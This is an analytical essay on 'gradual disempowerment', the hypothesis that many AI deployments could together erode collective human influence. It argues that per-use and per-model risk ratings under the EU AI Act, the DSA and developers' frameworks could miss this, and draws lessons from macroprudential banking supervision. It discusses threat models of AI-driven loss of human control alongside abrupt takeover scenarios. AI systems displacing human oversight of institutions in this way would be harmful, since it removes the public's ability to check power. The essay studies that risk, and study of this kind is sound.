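# Collective disempowerment by AI that domain-by-domain risk assessments miss: lessons from systemic financial oversight

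## What would it mean for AI risk ratings to miss a collective loss of human influence?

AI risk assessments estimate what harm an AI system could do and how likely that harm is. Companies, regulators and researchers mostly rate one product, one model or one kind of danger at a time, then decide whether they can accept the risk that remains. Since 2025 several researchers have argued that this method could miss a slower danger, usually called gradual disempowerment, in which people as a group lose their say over the economy, the state and culture because AI does more of the work for which those institutions used to need people. In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher who called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". Banking offers a partial precedent, since financial regulators long concentrated on single banks before they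 gave much weight to the banking system as a whole.

Imagine a city in the EU once every duty in the AI Act is in force. The Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts heavy duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. The city's tax office buys a system that checks returns and issues assessments. *Recital 59* of the Act excludes tools that tax authorities use in administrative proceedings from the high-risk law-enforcement class, so the office has little to prove. The largest bank uses AI to score loan applicants, and the police use it to weigh the reliability of evidence. Both uses are on the high-risk list in *Annex III*, so each system's maker has to run a full risk-management process, and both do. The newspaper drafts its coverage of local politics with a language model. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, AI-written text on public matters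 needs a label unless a competent person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The newspaper keeps one editor to meet these conditions.

Nobody has cheated, and residents probably gain from all four changes, but the institutions now need citizens less. The tax office can do without most of its clerks, and the bank can do without loan officers who knew the district. The newspaper no longer needs reporters or their sources, and the police no longer need detectives who might balk at a political case.

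Suppose the mayor wants to punish a neighbourhood that voted against her, using tax audits, refused loans, friendly coverage and a few prosecutions. In the old city, someone in any one of the four places might have stopped the plan by refusing to take part or leaking it. An assessor who rates the police system and takes the rest of the city as it is can write that three other obstacles remain, and the assessors of the other three systems can write the same. Each statement is true when it is written, but once all four systems are running, none of the obstacles is left.

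This is a toy example. Real cities have courts and elections, and human clerks also take bribes and hold grudges, so replacing them isn't pure loss. But the example does show that a set of ratings can be wrong as a whole even when each rating is correct. Whether anything like this happens at the scale of a country is an empirical question.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of this worry in *Position*, a paper they first circulated in January 2025 and published at a machine-learning conference that July. They define disempowerment as being unable to command resources or influence outcomes, so people can be comfortable and still disempowered, as a well-fed prisoner is.

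Aggregate disempowerment is a loss of people's collective ability to steer the economy, the state and culture, caused by many AI deployments together. This loss could be small or reversible. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that the loss could happen step by step and become permanent, without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues contrast it with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers more often discuss. They argue that AI can weaken explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and also the quieter influence that people have because institutions need them to function. They see the process ending in an "effectively irreversible" loss, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

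Disempowerment can be relative, meaning that people grow richer while their influence shrinks. Suppose households receive 50 of an economy's 100 units of income. If the economy grows tenfold while household income rises by half, households then receive 75 units out of 1,000. They can buy more than before, but their share of income has dropped from 50% to 7.5%, and their influence as customers, taxpayers and donors has probably dropped with it.

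Absolute disempowerment is the harsher case, in which people cannot secure their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to it, in which widespread use of AI displaces people from viable jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Poverty statistics would reflect that harm, but they would improve under relative disempowerment, at least for a while, so a government that tracks only living standards could mistake relative disempowerment for success.

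*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose influence gradually without any such event. This difference matters for risk ratings because the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. That definition works well for a leak, an accident or an attack. A gradual loss of influence has no obvious moment of occurrence, so an assessor would first have to choose a threshold and defend it.

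### Four units of assessment

Assessors rate AI risk at the level of the conversation, the use, the model or the threat area.

Rating conversations is the newest of these practices to be carried out at scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for situational disempowerment, the distortion of one person's beliefs, value judgments or actions in a particular situation. Rating a single conversation or action in this way is a per-interaction assessment. Privacy restrictions limited the study to single transcripts, and the paper distinguishes what it measures from the more permanent, structural disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues. Under its definition, people who see the world accurately and act on their own values are not situationally disempowered, even if the world doesn't conform to those values.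 A society of such people would therefore score perfectly in every conversation even if it had lost its collective influence.

For high-risk systems, the Act assesses risk use by use. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a maker must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when the system is used as intended or foreseeably misused, then reduce them to an acceptable level. The only risks that count are those the maker can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information about it. The maker of the bank's loan system can correct a bias against some group of applicants, but it's hard to see what change to that system would restore the influence residents lose when the bank, the tax office, the newspaper and the police all automate. The definition of foreseeable misuse does include behaviour that arises from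 interaction with other AI systems, but nobody in the invented city misuses a system.

The Act applies the term "systemic risk" to individual models, although the phrase suggests aggregate effects. The definition includes harm to society as a whole that can spread along the value chain, but the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. A hundred modest systems from different makers would therefore fall outside it, however much work they took over between them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) uses the term more widely, to also cover risks that arise where organisations build AI into large platforms, or into high-stakes processes in government, finance and law enforcement. The invented city might count as a systemic risk in that sense.

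Researchers also sort AI risk by threat area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and ask how much an AI system would help someone cause that type of harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that with AI assistance, one motivated person might manage what used to take teams of experts and a lot of money. It also has a separate category for systemic risks, which "don't require any single AI system to behave badly", so researchers have considered aggregate effects. Listing a danger is much easier than rating it, though. An evaluator can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but it's far less clear what to test to find out whether a population is losing control of its institutions.

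A per-domain assessment rates one area of use or one type of threat and treats the rest of society as fixed. That simplification is sensible for a single deployment. It becomes doubtful when thousands of organisations deploy AI in the same few years, because the rest of society then consists largely of other organisations' deployments.

Financial regulators faced the same difficulty and have names for the two approaches. The microprudential view aims to keep each financial institution sound. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) summarizes it as the idea that the system will stay stable if "each and every institution is sound". The macroprudential view aims to limit distress across the financial system, including joint failures. It treats risk as arising partly from how institutions react to one another. For example, tightening lending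 in a recession can be prudent for one bank but leave all banks worse off if they all do it.

Crockett, who then ran the Bank for International Settlements, quoted the motto in order to dispute it. Borio (2003) made the same objection in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, arguing that from a macroprudential perspective, the soundness of every institution is neither necessary nor sufficient for the soundness of the system. Both points apply to AI. A biased hiring tool can wrong many applicants and deserve a failing grade without reducing the public's collective influence. More troublingly, the public might lose that influence even if AI received passing grades in every domain.

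### A weak and a strong thesis

That last thought can mean two quite different things, and much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment seems to come from sliding between them.

The weak form of the thesis, that the ratings omit some aggregate effects, is close to trivial because every assessment leaves something out. The thesis becomes interesting if the omitted effect is real, bears on people's collective influence, and is large enough that someone would have decided differently had they known of it. Evidence for the omission comes mostly from reading the rules and published assessments to see what they cover. Article 9's limit to risks that a maker can reduce through design or information is already some evidence. Showing that the effect is real requires measurements of whole economies and states, with a change that nobody could have predicted by adding up the separate ratings.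 A fair test would also check whether other bodies already monitor the effect. Labour ministries, competition authorities and election regulators all monitor parts of it, and if together they monitor enough of it, its omission from AI risk ratings does little harm.

The strong form of the claim is that every rating can be acceptable while the total is catastrophic and permanent. How much is needed to support this depends on what "can" means. The example of the mayor and her four machines is nearly enough if it means "logically possible", but far more is needed if it means that there is a realistic chance of this happening to actual societies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a useful standard for such claims, which is that they should describe a credible pathway to a specified permanent endpoint, taking into account safeguards, the capacity that survives and opportunities to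 restore what people have lost.

Meeting that standard requires describing an endpoint, such as a situation in which no combination of votes, strikes, taxes, spending or refusals could change how a country's institutions run. It also requires a pathway from present conditions to that endpoint, and an explanation of why voters, courts and owners wouldn't interrupt it. Permanence has to be argued separately, because societies have recovered lost liberties before. The strong form also requires that the ratings along the way were acceptable by a reasonable standard. If the decisive step is a military system that any competent assessor would have rated unacceptable, the result may still be a catastrophe, but per-domain assessment would have caught it.

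Supporters of the strong form hold that humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI faithfully follows the instructions of the group that operates it. Rob Wiblin called this claim "slightly counterintuitive" when introducing an interview with the paper's co-author David Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Critics doubt that anyone has explained the steps by which this would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits the gradual scenarios with bringing society into what had been largely technological stories, but faults them for saying too little about the social domains they bring in. This criticism leaves open whether someone could supply the missing steps.

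The strong form implies the weak one, because ratings that are all acceptable on the way to a catastrophe have plainly omitted something. The weak form doesn't imply the strong one. In a wide range of cases between the two, people lose a great deal of influence for decades and then win it back. Finance is mainly relevant to these intermediate cases. Crockett cited International Monetary Fund estimates that the direct costs of banking crises had exceeded 10% of GDP in more than a dozen cases over fifteen years, and he traced such crises more often to exposures that groups of institutions shared than to the failure of a single one. These figures are good precedent for very large losses from decisions that looked reasonable one at a time, but not for a loss that nobody can ever reverse.

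The strong form is therefore a hypothesis about the future. Kulveit and colleagues write that the dynamic "could" lead to an irreversible loss. Figures from 2026 can support or undermine particular steps in the argument, such as whether institutions that need fewer people respond less to them, but they can't confirm that the loss would be permanent, because it hasn't happened.

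## Why did financial regulators stop judging banks only one at a time?

Regulators began assessing the banking system as a whole because banks that looked sound individually kept getting into trouble together, and the crisis of 2007–2009 made this too expensive to ignore. A few central bankers had the core of the argument for this change by 1979, and Crockett and Borio had set it out in detail by 2003, but the main international bodies didn't act on it until 2009. This history is useful to anyone who suspects that AI risk ratings miss a collective effect, because it explains how a system can be in bad shape even when each part is rated well, and shows how the people responsible for ratings reacted when someone told them so.

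### The first version of the argument

The German bank Bankhaus Herstatt failed in 1974. That December, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up a committee of supervisors that later became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Maes (2010), in *Alexandre Lamfalussy and the origins of the BIS macro-prudential approach to financial stability*, writes that Herstatt's collapse did much to shape the microprudential approach, which focuses on the soundness of individual banks.

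By the late 1970s some central bankers were worried about bank lending to developing countries. Oil prices had risen and banks were lending the oil exporters' money to these countries, but nobody had a good estimate of the total. Alexandre Lamfalussy, economic adviser at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a forum and research centre for central banks, wanted the 40 or 50 major commercial banks to report their claims on each country directly to the BIS.

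*The term "macroprudential"* (Clement, 2010) traces what is probably the first use of the word to the minutes of a June 1979 meeting, where the supervisors' committee discussed collecting data on international lending. The chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, said that the committee's remit did not cover macroeconomic problems, but did cover the "macro-prudential" problems that problems at single banks could grow into. That October David Holland, also of the Bank of England, signed a paper with three examples of what supervisors could miss by looking at banks one at a time. Each bank's lending might grow at a sustainable pace while total lending did not. Lenders might judge a country by how its past loans had performed and overlook the wider risk of lending to it. And banks tended to worry about interest rates while underestimating the risk of a market-wide funding shortage.

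Lamfalussy's working party used the new term "macroprudential" seven times in a 14-page report to the governors in early 1980, but the governors' public statement that April left it out. According to Clement, a draft had mentioned the need for supervisors to take a macroprudential view, and some people objected that this might make the supervisors' existing work look inadequate. Cooke's committee was also reluctant to use its tools for macroprudential purposes. The word didn't appear in a public document until 1986, after several Latin American countries had been through banking crises.

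### Borio's comparison

For the next twenty years people used "macroprudential" fairly loosely. Crockett tried to define it precisely in his speech to banking supervisors in September 2000, and Borio turned the definition into a comparison of two ways to think about risk. A simplified version of the comparison follows.

| | Microprudential | Macroprudential |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate aim | Limit distress at each institution | Limit distress across the system |
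| Final aim | Protect depositors and investors | Avoid losses of national output |
| Model of risk | Risk comes from outside | Risk comes partly from the institutions' own behaviour |
| Correlations and common exposures | Irrelevant | Important |
| How to set requirements | Bottom-up, from each institution's risk | Top-down, from the risk to the system |

Even when supervisors do their job well, protecting depositors does not always protect the wider economy. If a bank fails and deposit insurance repays its customers, they may still lose their jobs in the recession that follows. Crockett made this point about the banking crises of the 1990s, in which depositors often got their money back but then lost more as citizens.

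Borio compared the microprudential view of risk to a game against nature, in which a bank can choose how to bet but cannot affect the odds. In the macroprudential view, banks play against one another, and their moves help determine how much risk there is. Economists call this kind of risk endogenous.

Correlations don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a particular bank will fail. They matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how many banks will fail in the same month. This affects how a supervisor would set requirements. Working from the bottom up, she decides how safe each bank should be and accepts whatever total results. Working from the top down, she decides how large a loss the whole system can bear, then asks how much each bank adds to the chance of exceeding it. A bank that adds more has to meet a stricter standard. This doesn't always mean stricter rules overall: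 Crockett noted that the capital in the system could end up higher or lower, depending on the banks' sizes and how closely their exposures match. (Capital here means the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.)

Borio explained the difference by comparing the banking system to an investment portfolio in which each bank is one security. A microprudential supervisor worries equally about heavy losses on each security, while a macroprudential supervisor worries about heavy losses on the whole portfolio. To the macroprudential supervisor, a risky security may be harmless if it tends to do well when the others do badly. Borio acknowledged the analogy's limits. It treats banks and other financial firms alike, and it assumes that each institution's losses matter equally to the economy, regardless of its role. Also, an investor can usually take the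 odds as given, but in a banking system the odds depend partly on what the portfolio contains.

Borio's two columns are deliberate extremes, and supervisors before 2008 already drew on both. For example, they routinely looked for concentrations of lending across banks. Still, regulators who each reasoned sensibly from a different column could openly disagree. In the early 1990s one US supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, took a tougher line on banks' property loans, and the Federal Reserve worried that this would raise risk across the economy.

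### Why sound banks don't guarantee a sound system

Crockett objected that the motto about sound institutions may "strive for too much" and also "deliver too little".

Supervising banks one at a time aims to keep every bank sound. This is more than the economy needs, because the economy can survive the occasional failure of a badly run bank. A supervisor who tries to prevent every failure ends up protecting badly run banks, and creditors who expect a rescue stop checking whom they lend to.

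It is harder to say whether sound individual banks are enough to make the system stable. Crockett conceded that in one sense the motto is a truism: if every bank stayed solvent whatever happened, there could be no wave of bank failures. But a supervisor can certify only that a bank is sound under some range of prices and economic conditions. Those conditions depend partly on what the other banks do, so she is making an assumption about those banks. The four assessors in the invented city made the same kind of assumption about one another's systems.

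Suppose ten identical banks each own bonds worth 100, financed with 90 of debt and 10 of capital. Each follows a prudent rule that capital must be at least 10% of assets. Bad news lowers the price of the bonds by 2%. Each bank now has assets of 98 and capital of 8, which can support only 80 of assets, so it needs to sell 18 of bonds and use the proceeds to repay debt. If only one bank does this, the market absorbs the sale and the bank meets its rule again.

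If all ten banks try to sell at once, buyers might offer only 93 for bonds that had been worth 98. Each bank's capital then falls to 3, which supports assets of only 30, so each now needs to sell 63 instead of 18. The extra sales push the price down further, and if it reaches 90, every bank's capital is gone. The initial 2% loss came from outside, but the banks caused the rest by following a rule that any competent supervisor would have approved.

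The numbers are invented, but supervisors have acted on this reasoning. In 2002, the UK's Financial Services Authority relaxed its stress-test requirements for life insurers while share prices were falling sharply. It feared that insurers would sell shares to meet the tests and push prices down further (Knight, 2006, *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*).

Crockett called such cases fallacies of composition, in which people mistakenly infer that something is true of a whole because it is true of each part. He also pointed out that supervisors find this one hard to correct because nobody responsible for a single bank would tell it to keep lending freely in a recession for the sake of the other banks.

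### Who fails together

Macroprudential thinking has two dimensions. The cross-sectional dimension concerns how risk is spread across institutions at a given moment, especially which of them would fail together.

Before 2008, most people who thought about banking crises pictured a chain of failures, in which one bank fails, its creditors lose money, and some of them fail too. Borio accepted that this can happen, and listed Herstatt and Barings among failures that might have spread this way. But like Crockett, he blamed the most damaging crises mainly on shared exposures, for example to a property boom. In such a crisis, banks can fail together without one causing another's failure, because they all hold the same kind of loans and those loans go bad.

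Banks can end up with the same exposures by being careful. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied this in a mathematical model in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank that spreads its money over several assets lowers its own chance of failure, but if many banks spread their money in similar ways, the chance that several fail at once can rise. In the model, the expected cost of multiple failures depends largely on how much risk the banks take in total and how much their holdings differ.

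A simple example has two banks and two assets, X and Y. Each asset independently loses 1 with a probability of 9%, loses 3 with a probability of 1%, and otherwise loses nothing. A bank fails if it loses 0.9 or more.

If one bank holds only X and the other only Y, any loss causes the bank that suffers it to fail. Each bank has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

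Now suppose each bank holds half of each asset. If one asset loses 1 and the other loses nothing, each bank loses 0.5 and survives. A bank fails if at least one asset loses 3 (a probability of 1.99%) or if both lose 1 (0.81%), so each bank's chance of failure drops from 10% to 2.8%. A supervisor who rates the banks separately would correctly improve both ratings. But the banks now hold identical assets, so if one fails, the other does too. The chance that both fail has nearly tripled, from 1% to 2.8%.

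Whether this is a bad trade depends on how much damage each kind of failure does. When each bank holds one asset, there's an 18% chance that exactly one of them fails, and splitting the assets removes that risk. Splitting is worse on average only if a joint failure does more than ten times as much damage as a single one, which is quite possible if these two banks are the only lenders. Beale and colleagues assume that disruption grows disproportionately as more banks fail together, and the conclusion depends heavily on that assumption.

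The banks could also diversify differently from each other. Suppose a bank puts 80% of its money in X and 20% in Y. A loss of 3 on Y alone now costs it only 0.6, and its chance of failure is 1.9%. The other bank can favor X too or favor Y instead.

| What the banks hold | Each bank fails | Both banks fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Half of each asset, both banks | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
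| 80% X and 20% Y, both banks | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 80/20, with opposite tilts | 1.9% | 1% | 2.8% |

In the last two rows, which are perhaps the more instructive, every bank has the same chance of failure, but the chance that both will fail is almost twice as high when the tilts match. A supervisor who examined either bank on its own, however carefully, couldn't tell which of the two situations she was in.

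In the Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011), Rand called the aim "diverse diversification". The researchers would encourage it even when it makes a single bank somewhat more likely to fail, which it does not do with the numbers above. Beale suggested basing each bank's capital requirement on how much its strategy adds to the risk of the whole system. He also warned that more uniform regulation worldwide could make the next crash worse.

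These results come from simple models, so they don't measure how dangerous the overlaps between real banks are. They do show that it is logically possible for every separate rating to improve, and be accurate, while the outcome society fears most becomes more likely.

### How risk builds up in good years

The other dimension is time. In a boom, incomes and asset prices rise and few borrowers default. Lending looks safe, so banks lend more, which pushes prices higher still. In a downturn, the reverse happens. Economists call behaviour that amplifies these swings procyclical.

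Borio observed that the usual indicators of risk look best near the peak of a boom, which in hindsight is when the danger was greatest. Asset prices are high, banks set aside little for bad loans, and lenders demand only a small premium from risky borrowers. He suggested that risk rises during booms and only becomes visible in recessions. People are fairly good at judging which of two borrowers is riskier, but much worse at judging whether all borrowers have become riskier than they were five years ago.

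Better measurement would solve only part of the problem. Borio asked whether a bank manager would accept a certain loss of market share during a boom in the distant hope of winning it back in a slump. Even a manager who sees the danger clearly can be right to keep lending, given what other banks are doing.

The macroprudential remedy is to make banks build up capital in good years so they can use it in bad ones. In a 2009 VoxEU article, Borio compared this build-up of capital to a "soft" speed limit because it might also restrain the boom.

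### Resistance before the crisis

The remedy conflicted with the rules the Basel Committee was then proposing, known as Basel II. These would tie each bank's required capital more closely to measured risk, partly using the banks' own assessments. Measured risk falls in booms and rises in recessions, so required capital would tend to do the same. Borio cited evidence that requirements could swing by around 30% over a normal business cycle.

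*Tower of Contrarian Thinking* (Baker, 2020) reconstructs the dispute from archives and confidential interviews with BIS staff and central bankers. The chapter appeared in a book on the BIS that Borio co-edited, so it may favor the BIS. In October 1999 Crockett wrote to the Basel Committee's chairman, William McDonough of the New York Federal Reserve, to ask whether capital rules might be amplifying the financial cycle and whether it would be better to raise requirements in booms. Crockett then also chaired the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 countries had created after the Asian financial crisis.

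In March 2000 the Committee essentially said no in a ten-page reply. It argued that supervisors should generally reinforce the signals from banks' own risk models. In its view, a weak bank in a downturn should rebuild its capital, and letting it take on more risk would create bad incentives. This concern was reasonable, because a failing bank does have reasons to gamble with other people's money. But the Committee considered only the incentives of single banks and didn't answer Crockett's question about the system.

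Crockett then made the argument publicly in two speeches in 2000. A leading Federal Reserve official involved in Basel II complained to senior figures at the BIS about their tone and content. Some BIS staff were uneasy too, because the BIS hosts the Basel Committee and was now contradicting it. In 2001, academics connected to the London School of Economics told the Committee that Basel II would leave banks with less capital when the danger of a crisis was highest.

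In 2003 Borio and his colleague Bill White presented the case at Jackson Hole, the annual gathering of central bankers in the United States. They went beyond bank supervision, suggesting that central banks might raise interest rates to restrain a financial boom even when inflation was low. By Baker's account, Alan Greenspan, Ben Bernanke and others rejected the idea that interest rates would be useful for this. Mark Gertler, the economist who gave the formal response, doubted that the proposed warning signs would predict crises reliably and blamed instability on poor regulation.

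Gertler's doubt about prediction was reasonable. The best combined indicator Borio had reported caught 55% of 38 past crises over a three-year horizon, which is useful but misses nearly half. The rest of the discussion is harder to defend, because the audience barely engaged with the claim that financial markets amplify their own swings, and only Borio used the word "procyclicality".

Some officials were more receptive. Spain had banks set money aside according to their average losses over past cycles, and Hong Kong, South Korea and Thailand tightened limits on mortgage lending in good times. The Bank of England's financial stability team began to study endogenous risk but kept the work private because it saw little interest in the subject inside or outside the Bank.

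Knight, Crockett's successor at the BIS, reviewed progress in October 2006, less than a year before the crisis began. He thought awareness had grown a great deal but practice lagged behind. Many supervisors had a legal duty to protect depositors but no clear duty to protect the system. Tax authorities and accounting bodies had reservations about letting banks set money aside against future losses. Tightening standards during a boom is also unpopular.

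Knight also raised a problem that applies to any slow-moving danger. Analysts had pointed to financial imbalances for some time, and nothing had happened. He asked whether the imbalances were harmless or the risks were still growing. The evidence available in 2006 was compatible with both answers, though events settled the question fairly quickly. People who warn about gradual disempowerment could face the same question for decades.

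### Adoption after 2008

The crisis didn't change official thinking until 2009. In April 2008 the Financial Stability Forum was still recommending more transparency, more disclosure and better risk management by firms, though it also asked for further study of procyclicality. In February 2009 a working group of the G20, the forum of large rich and emerging economies, recommended that authorities have tools to deal with risks to the whole system. That April the Forum issued 17 recommendations on procyclicality, 11 of them to the Basel Committee, including one to develop a capital buffer that would rise in good times. The Committee was now being told to work on a proposal it had turned down from Crockett nine years earlier. The word "macroprudential" also spread quickly. When Clement searched the internet in 2010, he found about 123,000 references since January 2008, compared with about 5,000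 for the previous eight years.

Baker gives several reasons, besides the quality of the argument, why the idea was accepted at that moment. The BIS had already done the research, so officials who needed a plan quickly could use an existing one. Politicians wanted to show that they were doing something to prevent another crisis. One Bank of England official told Baker that a July 2009 report, which Crockett wrote with several well-known academics, did the most to persuade central bankers because of who had signed it.

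Crockett had partly expected this. In his 2000 speech, he recalled that economists treated the whole economy as a larger version of a single market until a world depression changed their minds. Bank supervisors needed a shock too, even though the argument for looking beyond individual banks had been in their own committee's minutes since 1979.

Governments then made specific people responsible for watching the whole system. In February 2011, the UK government and the Bank of England announced an interim Financial Policy Committee that would meet every quarter and publish a report on financial stability twice a year (Policy Exchange, *Financial policy, monetary policy and macroprudential regulation*, 2011). Supervisors kept rating banks one at a time, since a bank can still fail through its own mistakes, but they were no longer supposed to use those ratings to judge whether the system was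 safe.

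## What do current AI risk assessments examine, and what do they leave out?

Most AI risk schemes resemble bank supervision before 2009. Each assesses a particular use, model or platform, lists the harms that count, and sets a threshold above which someone must act. Several mention society as a whole, but none of the seven compared below requires anyone to assess the combined effects of different organisations' deployments.

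Two of the seven come from the EU AI Act, which has one set of rules for risky uses and another for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A third is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and a fourth is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other three are the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote and follow.

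| Scheme | What gets a rating | Harm at issue | Threshold | Do other deployments count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | One system in one use | Health, safety, fundamental rights | A place on the high-risk list | Only if they interact with the system |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | One model | Large-scale harm, including to society as a whole | Capabilities that match the most advanced models | Only uses built on the same model |
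| DSA | One platform or search engine | Illegal content, rights, elections, public health | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Only AI on the same platform |
| NIST framework | Whatever an organisation chooses | People, organisations, ecosystems | Each organisation sets its own | In principle, with no method for adding them up |
| Anthropic | The company's models | Catastrophe | Four capability or usage thresholds | Rival developers' models |
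| OpenAI | One model | Severe harm | "High" or "Critical" capability | Rival developers' models, in some cases |
| Google DeepMind | One model | Severe harm | "Critical capability levels" | Hardly |

### One use at a time

Besides its list of high-risk uses, the AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It imposes transparency duties on some of the remaining uses and leaves the rest unregulated. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, writes that this risk-based style of regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s in response to complaints of over-regulation. It lets regulators spend their limited time on the worst risks.

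Regulators who work this way must first decide whom or what the risk threatens. The AI Act mentions democracy alongside fundamental rights, so someone could argue that a loss of collective influence counts, but they would have to attribute the loss to a particular use of AI. The Act probably does not regulate many of the uses that replace clerks, such as drafting, scheduling and translation.

Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. As Fry explains, the maker must repeat the assessment if the system changes substantially. The maker does not have to repeat it if the system stays the same while every office around it automates.

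The Act does require makers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. This could reveal that a loan system is picking up errors from a tax system, but not the problem in the invented city, where the four systems need never exchange data. Public bodies and banks that score borrowers must also assess how their own high-risk uses affect people's fundamental rights, but each assessment covers only one use.

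None of this has been tried yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

### Systemic risk as a property of one model

Article 3(65) of the Act limits systemic risk to risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

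If ten companies each train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the presumption covers none of the models. Yet their combined training computation is five times the threshold, and together they might run most of a country's offices. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can consider its number of users when doing so, but it would still judge each model separately.

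In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that a definition based on the capabilities of single models "contradicts decades of research" on systemic risk. In finance, that research concentrates on how institutions interact. The 10²⁵ presumption could therefore exclude a small model on which critical infrastructure depends and include a large one that hardly anyone uses.

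Much depends on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues read in three ways:

- The type of risk must be absent from less advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with disinformation or cyberattacks.
- The risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models.
- The risk need only arise from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too.

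They would like the law to be more open but conclude that the second reading fits it best. Newer language models produce fewer hallucinations, or false statements, so under this reading the risk, oddly, may not count as specific to them, even if false statements do great damage across society. A model can also lose its classification when better ones appear, because it may no longer be among "the most advanced" even if just as many people use it for the same things.

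A gradual loss of influence might meet the definition under the second reading. More capable models can replace more kinds of work, so the risk plausibly rises with capability, and large-scale automation would certainly affect the EU market. The wording of the definition would then be less of an obstacle than how providers apply it. Each provider assesses what its own model contributes, and can truthfully report that its model is one of many.

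### What the Code of Practice names

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drawn up by experts in 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It names four risks that providers should treat as systemic: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition would not cover models that do exactly what their owners want, even if everyone else had lost their say in decisions.

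Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. The Code lists characteristics that make a risk more serious. Two of them, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal, are close to the core of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. Gradual disempowerment lacks another, high velocity, but the Code doesn't require a risk to have every characteristic.

So a conscientious provider could add gradual disempowerment to its list, but it is unclear whether any will. Hacker and colleagues doubt that even discrimination and environmental damage will get much attention in practice, because the Code focuses on the four named risks. Those harms are far better documented than a collective loss of influence, so providers may be even less likely to assess the latter.

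### Four criteria and a better law

Hacker and colleagues draw on finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to propose four criteria for systemic risk: the scale and scope of the damage, collective harm that goes beyond the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complexity, such as connections that let a failure spread. Gradual disempowerment would meet the first two if it happens. The strong thesis differs from weaker ones in claiming that it would also be irreversible.

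They also distinguish four levels at which such risks can arise:

1. **Single model.** Many organisations depend on one model, so its errors appear in hiring, lending and elsewhere at the same time.
2. **Multiple models.** Different models fail together, for instance because their makers used similar training data.
3. **Model and platform.** A large platform builds in AI, and feedback between the two spreads harm.
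4. **Model and institution.** Governments, courts or banks build AI into important decisions and entrench its faults.

The second level most closely resembles common exposure among banks, and the fourth describes the police and tax office in the invented city. Most of the paper's examples involve something going wrong, such as biased policing, synchronized errors or abusive images, whereas all four systems in the city work as intended. The criteria are broad enough to include this case, but an assessor who used the levels as a checklist of failures could easily overlook it.

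Hacker and colleagues think the DSA handles systemic risk better than the AI Act, although the DSA never defines the term. Its duties depend on how many people a platform reaches, so they don't lapse when a more advanced rival appears. A risk can count as systemic under the DSA without affecting the market. Article 34 also names broad harms that platforms must assess, including effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections. Critics worry that, without a definition, political pressure and bargaining with the platforms will determine what counts as a systemic risk.

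The DSA's clause on civic discourse is the one most likely to capture part of a gradual disempowerment. If a search engine's AI summaries drew so many readers away from local newspapers that the papers closed, the search company would have good reason to report it, but no reason to examine the tax office. The DSA also covers AI only where a very large platform or search engine uses it.

### Company frameworks and the problem of small contributions

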